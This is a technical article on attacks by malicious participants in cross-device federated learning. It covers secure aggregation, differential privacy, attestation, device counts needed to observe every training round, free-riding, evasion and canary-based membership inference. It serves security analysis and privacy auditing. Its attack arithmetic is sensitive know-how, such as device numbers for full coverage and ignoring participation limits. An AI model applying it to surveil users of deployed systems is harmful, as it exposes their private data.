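# Cross-device federated learning with a malicious participant: what receiving the global model allows

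## What a participating device receives

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. In its cross-device form, the data sit on phones and other consumer devices. A central server sends the current model to a group of devices, each device trains it briefly on its own data, and the server averages the changes that come back. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. The method was meant for tasks such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard, where the best training data are the messages people type, which few people would want to upload to a company.

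Google's Gboard keyboard became the best-known application. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta all ran production systems by 2024, and that variants of federated averaging were still among the most popular algorithms. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical application at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in any one round. Training runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The models rarely exceed 10 to 20 million parameters, because phones and their connections cannot handle more.

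Raw data never leave the device, but the server sends the unfinished model to every participating device, and those devices belong to the public. Whoever controls a device can read the model and can falsify the result sent back. A client is any participating device, and a malicious client is one whose controller does either of these things. The server is assumed to be honest unless stated otherwise.

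### One round of federated averaging

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for Android phones.

1. Selection. A phone contacts the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as Wi-Fi. Tens of thousands of phones may be available in a given window, and the server picks a few hundred at random. These are the cohort for the round.
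2. Download. The server sends each phone in the cohort a plan, which contains the training program and its settings, and a checkpoint, which contains the current value of every parameter in the global model.
3. Local training. The phone runs the program on data that the app has stored, for instance recently typed sentences.
4. Upload. The phone returns its update, meaning the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received.
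5. Averaging. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the global model and begins again with a new cohort.

Between 6% and 10% of phones drop out partway through a round, so the server typically invites 130% of the number it needs and ignores the stragglers. Gboard's next-word model had about 1.4 million parameters. It trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on text from 1.5 million users, an average of one new global model every two or three minutes.

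In symbols, let wₜ be the global model at the start of round t, Δₖ the update from client k, nₖ the number of training examples on that client, and n the total number of examples in the cohort. Then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

A client with more data therefore has more influence on the result. The original algorithm averages the returned models instead of the updates, which gives the same model because the weights add up to one. All fourteen software platforms compared in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still offer federated averaging.

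Suppose three clients are training a model that consists of a single number, w, which should match the average of all their data. The server sends each client w = 2.0. Each client then takes one training step, which moves w halfway towards the average of its own data.

| Client | Examples | Average of its data | Update | Examples × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4.0 | +1.0 | +10 |
| B | 30 | 2.4 | +0.2 | +6 |
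| C | 60 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −30 |

The last column sums to −14. Dividing by the 100 examples gives a change of −0.14, so the next global model is 1.86. The model has moved towards 1.72, the true average of all the data, although no client revealed its data to the others.

### Why the client needs the model itself

An update describes how to improve the model from a particular starting point. Suppose client C in the example had worked from an old copy of the model, w = 0, instead of the current 2.0. It would have moved up towards its average of 1.0 and reported +0.5. The server would have added that to a model already at 2.0 and arrived at 2.46, further from the right answer than before.

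The dependence is stronger in practice, because a client usually takes many training steps before it reports, and each step starts from the result of the one before. These local steps are the main way federated averaging reduces communication. Phones compute quickly but upload slowly, so it helps to do more work in each round and need fewer rounds. McMahan and colleagues reported a 10- to 100-fold reduction in rounds compared with a method that communicates after every step. A client needs all the model's parameters to take these steps, not just a summary of the model.

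Averaging also works badly unless the clients start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own set of 600 images. Averaging the networks' parameters produced a bad model when they had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, the average had a significantly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Sending every client the same global model at the start of each round gives them a common starting point.

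The download therefore gives each participant white-box access, which means possession of the parameters. Someone with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while a participant can also compute gradients, inspect individual layers and train further copies. Avent and colleagues note that the black-box setting is less relevant to federated learning for this reason. A participant can also read the model without contributing to it, because the download comes before the training. A phone that takes the checkpoint and then stops responding still has the parameters, and the server expects some phones to drop out in every round.

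Avent and colleagues consider two ways for the server to hide the model from the devices that train it. The first is to train inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory stays secret even from the device's owner. Many phones lack a suitable TEE, and those that exist may not be powerful enough for training. The second is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, but a single round of training a deep network this way can take very substantial computing resources. Daly and colleagues favour moving the training into TEEs on the server, so that phones no longer need the intermediate models.

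An attacker can get white-box access to the finished model without taking part in training. A company that trains a keyboard model with federated learning generally installs the finished model on its users' phones, possibly hundreds of millions of them, and anyone who fully compromises one of those phones can extract the parameters. Participation adds access to the intermediate models, which the public does not otherwise see, and the chance to influence the next one.

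### Many phones or a few institutions

Much research on attacks concerns federated learning in general, and the results do not always apply to phones. In cross-silo training, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that have agreed to build a model together without pooling their records. The system can address each client by name, and each client keeps its state between rounds and may take part in every round. A dishonest hospital could therefore observe the whole course of training, but its partners would know who it was.

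Phones differ on nearly all of these points. The server does not address them by name, and Avent and colleagues say a typical device will probably participate only once in a given training task. A single malicious client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous effect among institutions. An experiment with ten clients, all present in every round, is therefore closer to the hospital setting than to Gboard, even if its title suggests otherwise.

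### Who can see and change what

Avent and colleagues sort the possible adversaries by the point at which they have access. The table below condenses their scheme.

| Point of access | Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Anyone with full control of a participating device, as its owner or by breaking in | All messages from the server, including the global model, in the rounds the device joins | The training process, through what the device sends back |
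| Server | Anyone with full control of the server | All messages from clients, in all rounds | The training process as a whole |
| Outputs of training | Engineers and analysts | Possibly several outputs, such as series of intermediate models from different training runs | None listed |
| Deployed model | Everyone else | Answers from the final model on a partly compromised device, its parameters on a fully compromised one | None listed |

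The scheme also separates honest-but-curious clients and servers from malicious ones. An honest-but-curious client follows the protocol, training properly and returning a genuine update, but keeps a copy of each global model to study later. The server cannot detect this from the messages it receives, because they are identical to an honest client's. A malicious client can study the models in the same way, and can also tamper with training by altering its data or replacing its update with arbitrary numbers. Tampering leaves traces in the client's messages that a defender might detect. Studying the models leaves no such traces, so defences against poisoning do little to prevent it.

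A single phone receives the global model only when the server selects it, so it misses the versions in between, whereas a hospital in federated learning may receive every version. Avent and colleagues call the phone's position "stale whitebox". In the cross-device setting, they reserve full white-box access for an adversary with a large pool of devices that are likely to be chosen. An attacker therefore needs many devices to see the full sequence of models, and how many rounds it can realistically cover depends on how easily it can enrol them.

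Two consecutive models reveal more than either alone. If client A from the example also joins the next round, it can subtract 2.0 from 1.86 and learn that the cohort's average update was −0.14. It knows its own update was +1.0. If it also knows that it held a tenth of the examples, it can work out that the other two clients together contributed −0.24. This is fairly precise information about other people's data because there are only three clients. The same calculation would be much less precise with several hundred, and experiments are needed to determine whether the result would still be useful.

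### Secure aggregation

The server can spy on individuals more easily than any client can, because it receives each client's update separately. In a keyboard model, some parameters may change only if the user typed a particular word, so a single update can reveal words the user recently typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) builds its protocol up from a simple scheme in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its message and the other subtracts.

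The weighted updates in the example are +10, +6 and −30. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so their sum, −14, appears as 986. Clients A and B agree on a mask of 300, A and C on 450, and B and C on 120. The first client in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it. A sends 10 + 300 + 450 = 760. B sends 6 − 300 + 120 = −174, which appears as 826. C sends −30 − 450 − 120 = −600, which appears as 400. Each message looks random on its own, but the three add up to 1,986, or 986 modulo 1,000, which the server reads as −14. The full protocol generates the masks from short shared secrets and can recover the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out.

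This protects clients from a curious server. It doesn't protect them from a curious client, because the server adds the sum to the global model and sends the result, unmasked, to the next cohort. The 2016 analysis also assumes that all users follow the protocol. Suppose client A submits +100 instead of +10. Its masked message becomes 850 instead of 760, but the server can't infer anything from either number. The total becomes +76, and the global model moves from 2.0 to 2.76. A server that could see the separate contributions might have noticed that A's was ten times larger than it should have been, but the protocol hides malicious updates as well as honest ones.

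How often this conflict arises depends on the system. Google has used secure aggregation for some Gboard models, but five of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list do not offer it, and seven have no explicit defence against poisoning. These are published toolkits, some only simulators, so the count is weak evidence of what large companies run privately.

### Clipping, noise and user-level differential privacy

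Protection against people who read the model has to change the model itself. Differential privacy does this by adding randomness, in such a way that no single person's data can make much difference to the result. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks all the data of one user. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy at the user level if, for every set S of possible results,

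Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, chose whole users as the unit because one person may contribute thousands of typed words and may type the same sensitive phrase several times. Protecting each example separately would be insufficient.

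The formula limits what an attacker can infer. Suppose an attacker has a test for whether Maria's phone took part in training, with a false positive rate of 1%. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, if the phone did take part, the test can detect it at most about 2.7% of the time. With ε = 4.6, that limit rises to about 99%, so the formula guarantees almost no protection. Actual attacks may fall far short of the limit, so a large ε means a weak guarantee but not necessarily a successful attack. The guarantee also covers only one user at a time, so it does not hide facts that hold across many users, which are largely what the model is meant to learn.

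To achieve the guarantee, the server changes the averaging step in three ways. It first clips each update: if the update's length ‖Δₖ‖ exceeds a fixed limit L, the server shrinks it to length L and leaves its direction unchanged. It then averages the clipped updates, and finally it adds random Gaussian noise to every parameter. With equally weighted clients and an expected cohort of m,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/m) · Σₖ Δₖ · min(1, L / ‖Δₖ‖) + noise of standard deviation zL/m

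where z sets the amount of noise. No client can now move the average by more than L/m, and the noise is proportional to that amount. Larger cohorts thus need less noise for the same protection. In an experiment on a public dataset of 763,430 users, McMahan and colleagues reached 17.5% accuracy at next-word prediction without privacy, using 100 users per round. They matched that figure with ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, but needed about 5,000 users per round and roughly 60 times the computation. Their proof also relies on the server drawing users at random with a known probability, which is hard to arrange when phones come and go as they please.

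The server adds the noise before sending the model out again, so differential privacy protects against clients who collect intermediate models as well as people who see only the final one. It does not protect against the server itself, which handles the updates before adding the noise, and users must trust the server to add it. Secure aggregation and differential privacy therefore address different adversaries, and a system may well use both.

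Clipping also limits malicious updates. With L = 0.5, client A could claim an update of +10 and the server would still count it as +0.5. This is harder to enforce with secure aggregation, because a server that sees only the sum cannot clip individual updates. Each client has to clip its own, and a malicious client can skip that step. Cryptographic range proofs would let a client prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update, but Avent and colleagues still listed efficient range proofs as a research problem.

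## How an attacker gets in and how many models it sees

In the 2019 design of Google's training system by Bonawitz and colleagues, phones request to join. An app registers with training software on the phone and specifies the learning problem it will contribute to. Android starts this software periodically when the phone meets the conditions for training, and the software contacts the server and waits. The server selects its cohort from the waiting phones by reservoir sampling, which gives each phone the same chance of selection without requiring the server to know in advance how many will arrive. The server tells the others when to try again.

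The server invites spare phones in case others drop out, and the spares receive the model too. Bonawitz and colleagues logged about 1.47 million training sessions in one production population. The server accepted the phone's update in 75% of them. In 22%, it rejected the update because the phone reported too late, and another 2% were interrupted. In almost a quarter of the sessions, therefore, a phone received the model but contributed nothing, so an attacker that only collects models would not stand out by failing to contribute.

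Phones can also download a model's parameters to test it, which gives an attacker more chances to collect a model. *Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes a Gboard model that some phones trained while others tested its most recent version on their own data.

### Google's service for outside developers

Google later offered other companies a similar service for Android, called On-Device Personalization. Google's *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server* describes how a phone checks in, receives a task, and downloads a training plan and the latest version of the model. The main differences are on the server. The phone encrypts its update, and the program that combines the updates runs in a trusted execution environment. The key holders verify the program's identity before they let it decrypt anything. This protects users from whoever runs the server,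 but participants still receive the model.

Each company set up its own server and chose its own limits. The sample configuration in Google's *Create a federated learning job* has 2,000 phones per round and up to 1,000 rounds, and the same phone can participate in at most one of every three consecutive rounds. With those settings, one phone could in principle receive 334 of the 1,000 models. The sample also includes an evaluation task that sends a recent model to 200 more phones at a time. These are example values, so they don't show what any company used.

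On October 17, 2025, Google announced that it would retire the service and several other products, citing low adoption (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). It gave no shutdown date. According to Android's developer reference, Google's *android.adservices.ondevicepersonalization*, the programming interface is now deprecated, developers should stop integrating it, and future Android releases will not support it.

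The 2019 design no longer covers all of Gboard's training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now in production that trains Gboard models on Google's servers instead of on phones. The older design still matters because it is the best-documented example of training on phones.

### What attestation proves

Google wanted phones to participate anonymously, so it could not ask users to log in. Bonawitz and colleagues relied instead on remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed statement, which the server can check, that it is genuine and runs approved software. They used SafetyNet, Android's attestation service at the time, to keep out devices and apps that were not genuine. They claimed only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices.

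Attestation of this kind doesn't prove that a phone's data is honest. A genuine phone with an unmodified keyboard will pass even if its owner types nonsense. Bonawitz and colleagues mention that content farms could steer a model with uncompromised phones, but leave that problem open. Valid statements from a thousand phones also don't show that the phones belong to a thousand people. Anonymity makes shared ownership harder to discover. In Google's later service, the protocol code in Android Open Source Project's *task assignments.proto* (2023) forbids the server to put anything that could identify a specific device into an aggregation session's identifier.

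Attestation makes copying the model harder. The checkpoint is in the app's own storage, which an ordinary user cannot simply open. Someone who modifies the app or the operating system to reach it risks failing the attestation check, but an attacker who gains control without changing what the check measures would pass.

A stricter approach is to attest the training itself. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built a system called Sentinel that does this in four steps:

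1. The developer adds instructions to the training program that report which steps it executes and how it uses important variables, such as the data, the parameters and the gradients.
2. At the start of each round, the server sends the client the global model and a fresh random number.
3. During training, a recorder inside the client's trusted execution environment logs these reports. It then signs the log together with the update and the random number.
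4. The server compares the log with what correct training should look like, and leaves out the update if they do not match.

The random number prevents a client from submitting an old report with an old update. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients training image classifiers for 30 rounds, under attacks that either diverted the program to a malicious training routine or swapped the honest update for a crafted one. Some of these attacks planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a special mark in the image triggers. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 8% to 71% of marked images. With Sentinel it never worked, but the recorder was designed to log exactly the kinds of tampering that these attacks involve.

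Sentinel made training 8.7% to 20.0% slower and used 0.1% to 0.9% more memory. Zhang and colleagues measured this on Raspberry Pi computers, not phones, so the effect on a phone's battery and temperature is unknown. The server needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check a report. Checking a cohort of 6,500 phones would take a single processor roughly 41 seconds, which would be manageable.

The more serious limits come from Sentinel's assumptions. It relies on the trusted execution environment and some of the privileged software around it being secure, and it offers no full defence against an attacker with physical access. Zhang and colleagues had in mind military equipment, where the attacker breaks into somebody else's device remotely, whereas a phone's owner has physical access to it. The log can show that the training data stayed the same during training, but not that a person typed it.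 The server also receives each client's update alongside its report, although secure aggregation is meant to stop the server from seeing individual updates. Finally, Sentinel decides which updates count but doesn't control who receives the model, so a client that trains correctly can keep a copy and still pass every check.

### Compromised devices and fake clients

An attacker can obtain clients by taking over real users' phones, for instance with malware, or by simulating clients that have no real user. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that poisoning research is divided between these two approaches. Studies of compromised devices usually assume that the attacker controls less than 1% of clients, while studies of fake clients assume more than 10%.

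Compromised clients can cost an attacker far more than fake ones. Mozaffari and colleagues imagine an attacker that rents hacked devices, such as traffic cameras, for $1 each. Only one in a hundred has the target application and real data, so the attacker has to rent 10,000 devices, for $10,000, to get 100 compromised clients. Any 100 devices can serve as fake clients, for $100. These prices are assumptions, not market data, and phones may cost far more than cameras. The ratio of 100 to 1 follows from the assumption that 1% of devices have the application.

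Mozaffari and colleagues believe that fake clients cannot get into Gboard or Siri in large numbers, because those systems protect against them. Applications built on third-party software may be more exposed. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone could compromise real phones on a large scale.

Whether an attacker uses a real client or a fake one matters less for reading the model than for poisoning it. Real data help an attacker craft convincing malicious updates, but a client needs no data to receive the model. A fake client that the server accepts gets the same parameters as any other client.

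### The chance of seeing a round

Suppose N devices are eligible, and the server sends the model to n of them each round, chosen uniformly at random. The attacker controls k of the N. A given malicious device misses the round with probability 1 − n/N. The attacker misses it only if all k devices do, which happens with probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵏ. When n is a small fraction of N, this is close to e^(−kn/N), so

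P(attacker sees the round) ≈ 1 − e^(−kn/N)

An attacker needs only one selected device to get the model, because every device in the cohort receives the same one. n should count every device that receives the model, including phones whose updates arrive too late. The exponent kn/N is the average number of malicious devices in a cohort.

With N = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000, the formula gives the following.

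| Malicious devices | Average number per cohort | Chance of seeing a given round | Rounds missed out of 2,000, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,810 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 736 |
| 4,600 | 4.6 | 99% | 20 |
| 10,600 | 10.6 | 99.998% | 0.05 |

An attacker with 4,600 devices sees almost everything but has practically no chance of seeing every single round. The chance of missing none of T rounds is about exp(−T · e^(−kn/N)). Setting this to 95% and solving for k gives

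k ≈ (N/n) · ln(T / 0.051)

which is about 10,600 devices for 2,000 rounds. The last 1% of the models thus more than doubles the number of devices. Longer training adds little, however. If training ran for 4,000 rounds instead, the attacker would need only about 700 more devices, because the number of rounds enters through a logarithm.

With 10,600 devices, the attacker makes up only about 1% of each cohort. To hold a majority, it would have to compromise more than 500,000 of the million devices, about 47 times as many. With fake clients it would need more than a million, because they add to the population instead of converting existing devices. If the server clips updates, a 1% share of the cohort can supply at most 1% of the largest possible change to the model. Reading the models therefore takes far fewer devices than outvoting the other participants, though later sections cover what a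 small minority can still achieve. At the prices Mozaffari and colleagues assume, a complete set of models would cost $10,600 with fake clients and about $1.06 million with compromised ones.

An attacker needs an even smaller share of the devices when cohorts are large, because full coverage requires about 10 or 11 malicious devices per cohort on average, almost regardless of the cohort's size. In a cohort of 6,500, that is less than 0.2%. Gboard used large cohorts because differential privacy works better with them. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the estimated population and number of rounds for more than a dozen next-word prediction models, each trained with at least 6,500 phones per round. The last two columns below show the formula's results for four of them.

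| Language | Estimated population | Rounds | Devices to see 63% of rounds | Devices for a 95% chance of seeing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 130 | 1,200 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 650 | 6,800 |
| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 2,000 | 21,800 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 2,600 | 28,500 |

Training is much easier to observe for the smaller languages. An attacker with a few hundred phones could have seen most of the Portuguese model's training if selection had been uniform.

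### Uneven selection and limits on repeat participation

The old system was more likely to select phones that were available often or when few others were. Daly, Xiao and colleagues report on a Japanese model that Google trained in that system for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed, and 20.5 million never received a task. If every phone had had an equal chance in every round, about 15 million would have contributed.

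An attacker that owns its devices can keep them idle, charging and connected day and night, so it would see more rounds than the formula predicts. An attacker that has taken over other people's phones depends on when their owners charge them, so the formula is probably more accurate in that case.

Limits on how often a phone can participate hinder the first kind of attacker. Yang, Andrew and colleagues describe a minimum delay before a phone may check in again, partly so that no device has too much weight in training. Gboard later used longer delays because its privacy guarantee depends on how often one device can contribute. For the models that Xu and colleagues list, a phone had to wait between 48 and 144 hours. A single phone that obeyed the limit therefore saw few versions of the global model. It could take part in at most 7 of the 2,800 rounds for US English, and at most 3 of the 3,600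 for Brazilian Portuguese.

The limit affects a large pool of phones less. When every phone has to pause after participating, honest and malicious phones pause in the same proportion, so the attacker's share of the phones waiting to be selected stays at k/N and the formula still holds approximately. The limit restricts the advantage of always being available. For US English, the average phone would have taken part about once in 2,000 rounds, but the shortest gap between two participations by the same phone was 371 rounds. A phone that was always ready could have participated up to five times as often as the average. At best, this would reduce the 21,800 devices in the table to about 4,000.

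These figures assume that malicious phones keep to the limit. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes a scheme in which each client itself records when it last participated and waits until enough rounds have passed. Xu and colleagues therefore state their privacy guarantee only for "well-behaved clients". A modified client that got past attestation could ignore the delay, and the server in an anonymous system would have little means of detecting it.

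An attacker who ignores the limit would do better than in a system with no limit. In the example with a million devices, suppose honest phones must wait 500 rounds. About half of them are then waiting at any time, so each malicious phone that keeps checking in has twice the usual chance of selection. Full coverage would take about 5,300 devices instead of 10,600.

### What possession alone allows

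The simplest thing an attacker can do with the model is copy it, then put it in a competing product or train it further on other data. The plan also helps the attacker, since it contains the model's structure, the rules for choosing training examples and the number of passes over the data. Some systems not designed for phones include protections against copying. Daly, Xiao and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, which can run the training inside protected hardware on the client, partly to keep the model secret from the client's owner.

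A copy also lets an attacker search for inputs that fool the model. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on users' phones. With the parameters, an attacker can compute how each small change to a message would affect the filter's output, and keep changing the message until the filter lets it through. The attacker can do this privately, so nobody sees the failed attempts. The finished message will probably get past other users' filters, because their phones run the same model. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2022) call these internal evasion attacks in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They found that training the shared model on such inputs helped only to a limited extent. Combining this training with personalised models, so that each client's copy differs somewhat from the attacker's, increased robustness by 60% compared with this training alone.

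A participant may also want the model without contributing to its training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) studies clients that have no data but return fake updates. One method is to subtract an earlier global model from a later one and send back the difference, with some random noise added as a disguise. The difference resembles a real update because it follows the direction training has been moving.

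In the three-client example from the previous section, the global model moved from 2.0 to 1.86. If client A stops training, it can report that change, −0.14, as its next update instead of the honest +1.07. The model then moves to about 1.67 instead of 1.79, because A's data no longer pull it upwards. A still receives the resulting model, which the other clients' data determine. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved that training can still converge to the honest participants' model under such an attack. They note that returning the model unchanged is easy to detect, so a free-rider needs to disguise its update. Sentinel should catch both the unchanged and the disguised versions, since neither comes with a valid record of training.

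Free-riding makes most sense when participants receive the model as a reward, as a group of hospitals might. Phone users have less reason to do it because they get the finished keyboard model anyway. But an attacker with fake clients can free-ride to keep collecting models without having real data or failing conspicuously in every round.

Intermediate models add fairly little to the finished one for an attacker who wants to copy or evade it. They are usually less accurate, and Bonawitz and colleagues say that Google did not use models still in training to make predictions for users. But they give the attacker earlier access, sometimes by weeks or months. Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe an English model that trained for 85 days in the old system. The attacker may also receive models that are never released, because engineers ran several experiments a day and tested finished models before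 release.

Intermediate models are useful to an attacker mainly because they reveal more about other participants than the finished model does. The finished Japanese model combined 19.5 million contributions from 3,000 rounds, so an attacker with only that model has to look for one person's influence among all of them. The difference between two consecutive models reflects a single cohort of about 6,500 phones, plus any noise the server added.

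## Detecting one person's participation from every model or only the last

Suppose an attacker wants to find out whether Maria's phone took part in training. This kind of attack is called membership inference.

*One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) measures how much seeing the intermediate models helps such an attacker, compared with seeing only the last one. The researchers developed the test for privacy auditing, in which a developer attacks its own training process and uses the attack's success to estimate epsilon. An audit shows how close a particular attack comes to the limit that differential privacy sets.

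### The canary test

1. The auditor adds test clients, called canaries, to the population. Each canary has a vector pointing in a random direction, with one number for every parameter of the model.
2. When the server selects a canary, the canary returns this vector instead of a trained update, scaled to the greatest length that clipping allows.
3. For each round, the auditor computes the cosine of the angle between the canary's vector and the change in the global model. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.
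4. An observer of all rounds keeps the highest of these cosines for each canary. An observer of the last model has only one cosine, between the vector and that model.
5. The auditor compares these scores with those of random vectors that no client ever sent. The less the two groups overlap, the higher the estimate of epsilon.

The test works because random vectors with many components are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4.1 million parameters, as in the main experiment, the cosine between a random vector and an unrelated one has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4,100,000, or about 0.0005. A canary's vector therefore barely overlaps with the honest updates, and the auditor can choose it without knowing anything about the honest clients' data.

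A canary that took part is easy to detect. Suppose it joins 167 honest clients whose updates are as long as its own. Even if all the honest updates point in the same direction, the canary's cosine with the sum of all 168 updates is 0.006, 12 standard deviations above zero.

Noise makes the canary harder to find. Let z again be the amount of noise, as a multiple of the clipping limit. When the noise outweighs the honest updates, the canary's cosine in its own round is about 1/z standard deviations above zero, which is 10 for z = 0.1 and 4.3 for z = 0.23.

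### The measurements

Andrew and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model on public posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Training ran for 2,048 rounds with 167 clients per round, and each of the 341,000 clients took part exactly once. The researchers added 1,000 random vectors to training as canaries and kept another 1,000 out for comparison. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

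The analytical epsilon below is the theoretical limit for an attacker who sees every model and knows which round the target took part in.

| Noise (z) | Analytical epsilon | Estimate from all models | Estimate from the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

Epsilon limits how much an attacker's belief can change. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Maria's phone took part, or odds of 1 to 9. Apart from the small allowance δ, the evidence can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1.18, that factor is 3.25, which raises the odds to at most 0.36 to 1, or a 27% chance. With ε = 89.4, the limit is indistinguishable from certainty. Both values of ε are estimates for the second-highest noise level, so the same training run could leave one attacker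 with a weak suspicion and another with practically no doubt. Most observations would change the first attacker's belief by less than the maximum.

Andrew and colleagues got a similar result in a second experiment. They trained a model with 1.2 million parameters to recognise characters from EMNIST, a collection of handwriting by 3,383 people, with 34 clients per round and five passes over the population. At an analytical epsilon of 33.8, the estimate was 17.9 using every model and 1.20 using only the last. With more noise, at an analytical epsilon of 12.0, the estimates fell to 1.50 and 0.74, and the gap between them narrowed.

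Adding noise lowered accuracy on Stack Overflow from 25.3% without noise to 24.0% at an analytical epsilon of 194, and to 20.6% at 28.9. The noise used at 194 might be enough to stop the canary attack if attackers could see only the last model. If they could see every model, a developer would need an amount closer to that used at 28.9.

### Why a single contribution is hard to find in the last model

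The server adds fresh noise in every round, so the last model contains the noise from all 2,048 rounds, while a canary that takes part once contributes to only one. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it is about 45 times larger in the last model than in a single round's change. At the lowest noise level in the table, the canary's signal falls from as much as 20 standard deviations to about 0.45.

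In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) developed this reasoning into a formula for estimating epsilon when only the last model is visible. The formula is exact if the loss function is linear, meaning that a person's data push the parameters the same way at every step. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, but the formula is still a fairly good approximation here. Adapted to a single contribution, it gives epsilons of about 2.0, 0.95 and 0.4 for the three noise levels, compared with measured values of 1.97, 1.18 and 0.57. Random error may explain much of the difference. When Andrew and colleagues simulated a case with a true epsilon of 1.0 and 1,000 canaries, their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14.

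The same arithmetic gives the share of canaries an attacker would detect at a false positive rate of 1%. The figures below account for the added noise but no other disturbance, so they somewhat overstate this share.

| Noise (z) | All models, round known | All models, round unknown | Last model, one contribution | Last model, eight contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0496 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 3.0% | 89% |
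| 0.0986 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1.8% | 30% |
| 0.2317 | 98% | 46% | 1.3% | 6% |

The bottom row helps explain why the all-models estimate on Stack Overflow dropped to 2.69 although the theoretical limit was 30. An attacker who doesn't know the round has to search all 2,048 rounds, and across them the highest cosine of a vector that never took part is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above zero by chance. A real canary at 4.3 standard deviations is therefore easy to miss. An attacker who knew when Maria's phone was charging could search fewer rounds and do better.

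Repeated participation has a large effect because a canary sends the same vector every time, so its contributions add up faster than the noise does. Andrew and colleagues tested canaries that took part one, two, four or eight times, and the last-model estimate rose sharply with each increase at every noise level. Real users' contributions would add up less, since their updates change as the model and their data change. Still, the result is a reason to limit how often a phone can contribute, and Gboard's limits on repeat participation therefore also protect users against people who see only the finished model.

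Hiding the intermediate models may not help if a client contributes in every round. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, tested this in centralised training by inserting an artificial contribution into a single parameter at every step. Their attack used only the last model but reached the theoretical limit for an attacker who sees every model. The last model is the sum of all the steps, so when every step contains the same signal, seeing the steps separately adds little. The attack fell short of the limit when the contribution was inserted only every fifth step, and fell further short at every twenty-fifth. Phones may take part only once in thousands of rounds, unlike a hospital that joins every round.

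### Seeing only some of the rounds

The all-models estimates assume that the attacker receives every model. Isolating one round's change takes two consecutive models. An attacker with an average of one malicious phone per cohort receives 63% of the models, by the formula in the previous section, so it can isolate the change in only about 40% (0.63²) of rounds. An attacker that receives 99% of the models can do so in 98% of rounds. A single phone that must skip at least one round after taking part never receives two consecutive models, so it can never isolate one round's change.

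The attacker can still get some information about the remaining rounds by subtracting across a gap. If it misses one model, it gets the combined change from two rounds, with noise √2 times as large. At 63% coverage, about 29% of all rounds fall in such pairs and another 16% in groups of three. The rest of the remaining rounds fall in longer groups.

How much these gaps hinder detection depends on the noise. At z = 0.0986, combining two rounds reduces a canary's signal from 10.1 to 7.2 standard deviations. This is still easy to detect, so an attacker doesn't need the thousands of extra devices required for complete coverage. At z = 0.2317, the signal falls from 4.3 to 3.1, which is lower than the highest value a search of all the rounds would typically produce by chance, so missing models make detection much harder.

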